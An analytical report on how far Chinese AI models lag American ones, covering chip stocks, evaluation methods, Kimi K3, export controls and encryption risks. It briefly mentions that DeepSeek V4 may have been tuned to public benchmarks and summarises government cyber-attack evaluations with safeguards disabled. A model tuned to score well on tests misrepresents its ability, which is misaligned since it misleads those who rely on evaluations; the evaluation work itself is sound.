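China's stock of AI chips has grown quickly in 2026. Huawei is expected to make 880,000 H100e, about four fifths of Chinese production, so domestic chips should add 1.1 million. Nvidia delivered roughly 100,000 H200s, and smugglers would add another 480,000 if they kept up their 2025 pace. That would bring China to about 3.5 million, nearly twice what it had a year earlier. But the world's stock will more than double, because Nvidia alone is making 23 million H100e this year. On these figures, China's share falls to just under 8 percent.

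Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, use a database of chip imports and put China's share slightly higher, at about 10 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022, compared with 72 percent for the United States. Feith (2026), in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which expects Huawei to make the equivalent of only 62,000 to 160,000 B300s this year, or about 220,000 to 560,000 H100e. These estimates differ too much to show whether China's share is rising or falling, but they do show that its compute is still growing fast, so the controls have not capped it.

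### How evaluators measure the lag

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many tests into one scale. The method comes from school examinations, where statisticians estimate how able each pupil is and how hard each question is from the same set of answers. In its simplest form,

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − capability))

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Epoch AI also estimates how sharply each test separates models of similar ability. A model can get a score without taking every test, and doing well on an easy test raises its score very little.

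Epoch AI calculates the lag by taking the best Chinese model on a given day and finding the last date on which the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. It repeats this for every day with scores for both countries. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months. The shortest lag was four months and the longest was 14, the time it took a Chinese model to pass GPT-4. Every model that set a new high score in those years was American.

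The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, uses a similar statistical method with its own choice of tests. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it called the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated so far, and put it about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own tests had suggested two months. The two sets of tests give such different answers because V4 did well on familiar public tests and much worse on others:

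| Test | Questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME, mathematics | yes | 97% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond, science | yes | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software | yes | 74% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract reasoning | mostly withheld | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench, software | no | 44% | 78% |

One explanation is that DeepSeek tuned V4 to the public tests, or that their questions were in its training text. Another is that the public tests have become too easy. When GPT-5.5 answers every question on a mathematics test correctly, the test cannot measure how much better it is than a model that scores 97 percent. Both explanations probably contribute. On CAISI's overall scale the two models are 460 points apart, which means GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving.

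CAISI has a stake in the result because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that "American AI dominates". But CAISI fixed its list of tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running V4 properly. Its eight-month estimate is also close to the average from Epoch AI, which has no such stake.

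In March 2026, Stanford University's AI Index found the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one on a public leaderboard, where users compare two answers and vote for the better one. The percentage means little, because the zero point of such ratings is arbitrary. In July, for example, The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported that Kimi K3 had a rating of 1,679 for front-end code on a similar leaderboard, 2.9 percent above Claude Fable 5's 1,631. If that leaderboard uses the usual chess-style scale, voters preferred K3's work about 57 percent of the time. Votes also depend on what people ask, and both countries' models can handle most everyday requests well. The leaderboard shows that a typical user would hardly notice the gap, which matters commercially, but it can't measure a lead on problems that few users pose.

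### Kimi K3 and the American releases that followed

Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026, and the next day Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead*. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

The evidence for this was real but narrow. The AI testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) rated K3 level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both only a few months old, and behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the company's index. More than half of that index consists of agent tasks and short programming problems, at which K3 is especially good. K3's preliminary ECI of 155.5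 puts it between GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, which makes it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

K3 was much further behind in areas that Moonshot had left out of its own published tests. It solved about 39 percent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, while some American models solved close to 90 percent. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI jointly tested whether it could carry out cyberattacks. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser. The best American models did so in 20 of 41 attempts on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the American models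 reached step 28.5. The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results compare what the models can do, regardless of what they would normally refuse.

Release dates also distort the lag. It drops suddenly when a Chinese laboratory releases a strong model, then grows by a day each day until the next one. K3 appeared just after a big Chinese advance and just before several American ones. In July it was about 6 ECI points behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, and by late that month K3 was more than 18 points behind the leader.

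As of 5 December, K3 was as capable as American models from nine to ten months earlier. China's lag is shorter if a newer Chinese model has overtaken K3, and Kan, Megalaa and colleagues were already testing several newer ones in November (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). A seven-month lag would require a Chinese model with an ECI of about 159, which GPT-5.5 Pro reached in April. Scaling01's trend lines show Chinese models reaching 161 in late December if Moonshot keeps up its pace, or in March 2027 if Chinese models as a group keep up theirs. A lag of six to ten months is therefore a reasonable guess for the end of 2026.

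| Measure | Date | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months |
| Public leaderboard | March 2026 | 2.7 percent |
| DeepSeek's own tests of V4 Pro | April 2026 | about 2 months |
| CAISI's tests of V4 Pro | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| K3 on the Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| K3 on the ECI | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| K3 on the ECI | December 2026 | 9 to 10 months, less if a newer Chinese model is better |

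All of these measures look back to when American models reached China's present level. A forward-looking measure estimates how long China will take to reach the present American level. Scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview about 11 months after Anthropic launched it in April 2026. The forward-looking lag is longer because the American lead has been growing.

The American lead is longer still if unreleased models are counted. Anthropic's staff began using a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before its launch. Chinese laboratories also finish their models before releasing them, so only the difference in waiting time adds to the lead. Scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing in the United States adds about a month to the lead.

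### What the compute gap predicts

The delay formula, L = ln(k) / ln(g), turns the leader's k-fold advantage in compute into a lag. The earlier calculations took g, the yearly growth of the frontier's effective compute, to be 13.5 (4.5-fold from larger training runs times threefold from better algorithms). Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If training runs grew only that fast, g would be 7.5 and every lag would be longer.

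| Comparison | k | Lag if g = 13.5 | Lag if g = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute since 2022, United States and China | 7.2 | 9 months | 12 months |
| Training of GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking (2025) | 16 | 13 months | 16 months |
| Training of Grok 4 and Qwen3-235B (2025) | 104 | 21 months | 28 months |

The training figures are Epoch AI's estimates, and it labels those for GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 as speculative. Grok 4 is also a poor basis for comparison, because GPT-5 came out a month later and scored higher with about an eighth of the compute.

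Every predicted lag in the table is longer than the measured average of seven months. The formula gives a lag of seven months for a rival with between a fifth and a third of the leader's effective compute. China has about a seventh of the American total, and its laboratories have trained their best models with less than that. If the comparison between GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking is typical, Chinese laboratories have made up a factor of more than three in compute by other means.

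Several things could explain that factor. Chinese companies rent chips that the national totals leave out, and they train their models on American models' answers. They may also put a larger share of their chips into a single training run, since American companies need a lot of compute to serve their customers. Better Chinese algorithms could also contribute, at least until American laboratories copy them.

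So China's compute disadvantage is enough to explain why it is behind. If anything, that disadvantage should have left China further behind.

### What else could hold China back

The history of the lag fits badly with the idea that the controls caused most of it. The lag was longest in the spring of 2024, when no Chinese model had yet matched GPT-4, even though Chinese laboratories had been able to buy H800s until October 2023. It then shrank while the controls became stricter. A late start probably explains much of the early lag, because OpenAI had years of experience with large language models before most Chinese companies tried to build one. Epoch AI's data begin in January 2023, so they can't show how far behind China was before the first controls.

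This history does not show that the controls failed. Followers usually catch up quickly at first because the leader has already shown what is possible, and China might have closed the gap completely if it had been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Controls also take longer to work when buyers have stockpiled chips. But China's early lag is a good reason not to attribute all of its later lag to the controls.

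Lower spending by Chinese companies also helps explain the gap. Allen expected five American companies to spend more than $450 billion on AI in 2026, while Nvidia's managers estimated the whole Chinese market for the company's chips at $50 billion. Even with free access to Nvidia's products, Chinese companies would have bought far fewer than their American rivals.

Talent is harder to assess. Scaling01 lists it among the American advantages, but DeepSeek's engineering is good enough that talent is unlikely to explain a seven-month lag. American secrecy may matter more, since Chinese labs have to rediscover any method that OpenAI keeps to itself, however many chips they have.

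Some of the lag could be a choice. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that American companies are racing to build the most capable AI regardless of cost, while China is racing to reach as many users as possible with free models that are good enough. This describes Chinese strategy well but is a weaker explanation of the lag, because a company content with good enough would hardly have built K3, a model too large for it to serve comfortably. Feith notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called their limited access to advanced chips the major constraint on their ambitions.

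Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, told senators that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and has an interest in the answer. Even if the claim is true, it covers only factors that Washington can control, and others could matter more.

### A rough estimate of the controls' effect

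A crude calculation suggests how much of the lag the controls caused. If, without the controls, China had spent Nvidia's figure of $50 billion a year on B300s at $40,000 each, it would have bought 1.25 million chips a year, or about 4.4 million H100e. The figures above imply that China will add about 1.7 million H100e in 2026 from all sources. On these assumptions, it would have added 2.6 times as much, even with no Ascends or smuggled chips.

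By the formula, 2.6 times as much compute is worth 4.4 months if g is 13.5 and 5.7 months if g is 7.5. Nvidia's production capacity is limited, so many of the chips sold to China would have been diverted from American buyers, which would have narrowed the gap by up to another month.

The lag predicted from the national totals was 9 to 12 months, so the controls would explain about half of it and higher American spending would explain most of the rest. By the same proportion, the controls would explain three or four months of the measured seven-month lag.

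This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Nvidia has an incentive to describe the Chinese market as large, and a smaller market would mean a smaller effect. Part of the shortage was Beijing's choice, although Beijing might have been less suspicious of American chips if the controls had never existed. The effect could also be larger than estimated, because Chinese companies might have spent much more than $50 billion if they had been sure of getting the best chips every year. The calculation also leaves out the controls on chipmaking machines and memory, without which Huawei would be making more and better chips.

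Still, the controls seem to explain some of China's lag but not all of it. If they had no effect, more than doubling China's supply of new compute would not have improved its models, which contradicts what Chinese executives say and how AI has progressed elsewhere. For the controls to explain the whole lag, Chinese companies would have to have matched American ones without the controls while spending a fraction as much.

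### What a few months are worth

A seven-month lag matters because models change a great deal in that time. Scaling01 reports that the length of software task an AI model can complete, measured by how long the task would take a person, doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model seven months ahead can handle tasks more than three times as long.

Events in early December 2026 tested what such a lead is good for in practice. American AI companies had privately told the government about previously unknown weaknesses in encryption now in use. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged an immediate move to post-quantum encryption, a newer kind designed to withstand quantum computers, although the authorities saw no immediate and widespread threat.

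In an article on Jensen Huang's testimony, published three days later, McGuire connects the encryption warning to chip smuggling and treats the American lead as critical. The reasoning is that the country with the best models will find weaknesses in encryption first. It can then replace its encryption before a rival finds the same weaknesses and its spies start using them.

This works only if the switch to post-quantum encryption is finished within the lead. The United States published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, and governments have set deadlines for the switch that run to 2035 (Parekh, 2026, *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door*). Google wants the world to be ready by 2029 (Semafor, *Cryptography must prepare for quantum computing, Google warns*). A lead of seven months from December 2026 ends in July 2027. That may be long enough to protect the most sensitive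 government systems and the large services that can update their software centrally, but it is far too short for everything else. A lead also doesn't protect messages that an adversary has already recorded and can decrypt later.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, is sceptical that anyone can keep such knowledge contained. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that no one can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within national borders or a handful of AI laboratories. She favours careful disclosure, with time to repair systems, but opposes slowing the research itself. (She co-founded a company that sells encryption products.)

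Goldwasser argues against limits on research, not against export controls. She and McGuire could both support a faster switch, but they disagree about how secure a lead is. If finding a weakness takes a frontier model and a lot of compute, a rival must wait until its own models are good enough, and chip controls lengthen the wait. But a mathematical idea can be sent in an email. Researchers who hear even a rumour that a particular system is weak know where to look, and the lead could then shrink from months to days. Defenders are safest assuming they have less time than the measured lag suggests.

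The lead may be worth much more if AI speeds up AI research, because the laboratory seven months ahead could use its better models to pull further ahead. Lohn describes the American goal as AI that can improve itself, leading to "runaway advantages". If that happens, the half of the lag that the controls may have caused would be very valuable.

### Matching a model and running it at scale

The lag measures when China first has a model of a given ability, not how much work that model can do. The United States has 72 percent of the world's compute and China has 10 percent, so if both used their chips equally well, the United States could run about seven copies of a model for every one in China. As companies put large teams of AI agents to work on software and research, the number of copies a country can run becomes part of its AI capability. Moonshot was a small example in July, when it closed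 sign-ups because it had a strong model but too few chips to run it.

The ratio of seven to one probably overstates the difference, however, because H100e measures arithmetic, and writing answers depends more on how fast a chip reads memory. China bought nearly 1.5 million H20s before the 2025 ban, for almost $18 billion, and Epoch AI counts them as only 220,000 H100e. But each H20 reads memory somewhat faster than an H100, so for writing answers to a few users at a time, they are equivalent to about 1.75 million H100s. Newer American chips also have faster memory than the H100, but their advantage in memory is smaller than their advantage in arithmetic.

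People outside China can use Chinese models even if China is short of chips. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so once Moonshot posted K3's parameters in late July, an American cloud company with plenty of Blackwell chips could serve it more easily than Moonshot could. Governments, companies and criminals now have access to models only a few months behind the best. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

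A model that is months behind is good enough for some purposes. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It derived the attacks from security patches that had not yet reached users.
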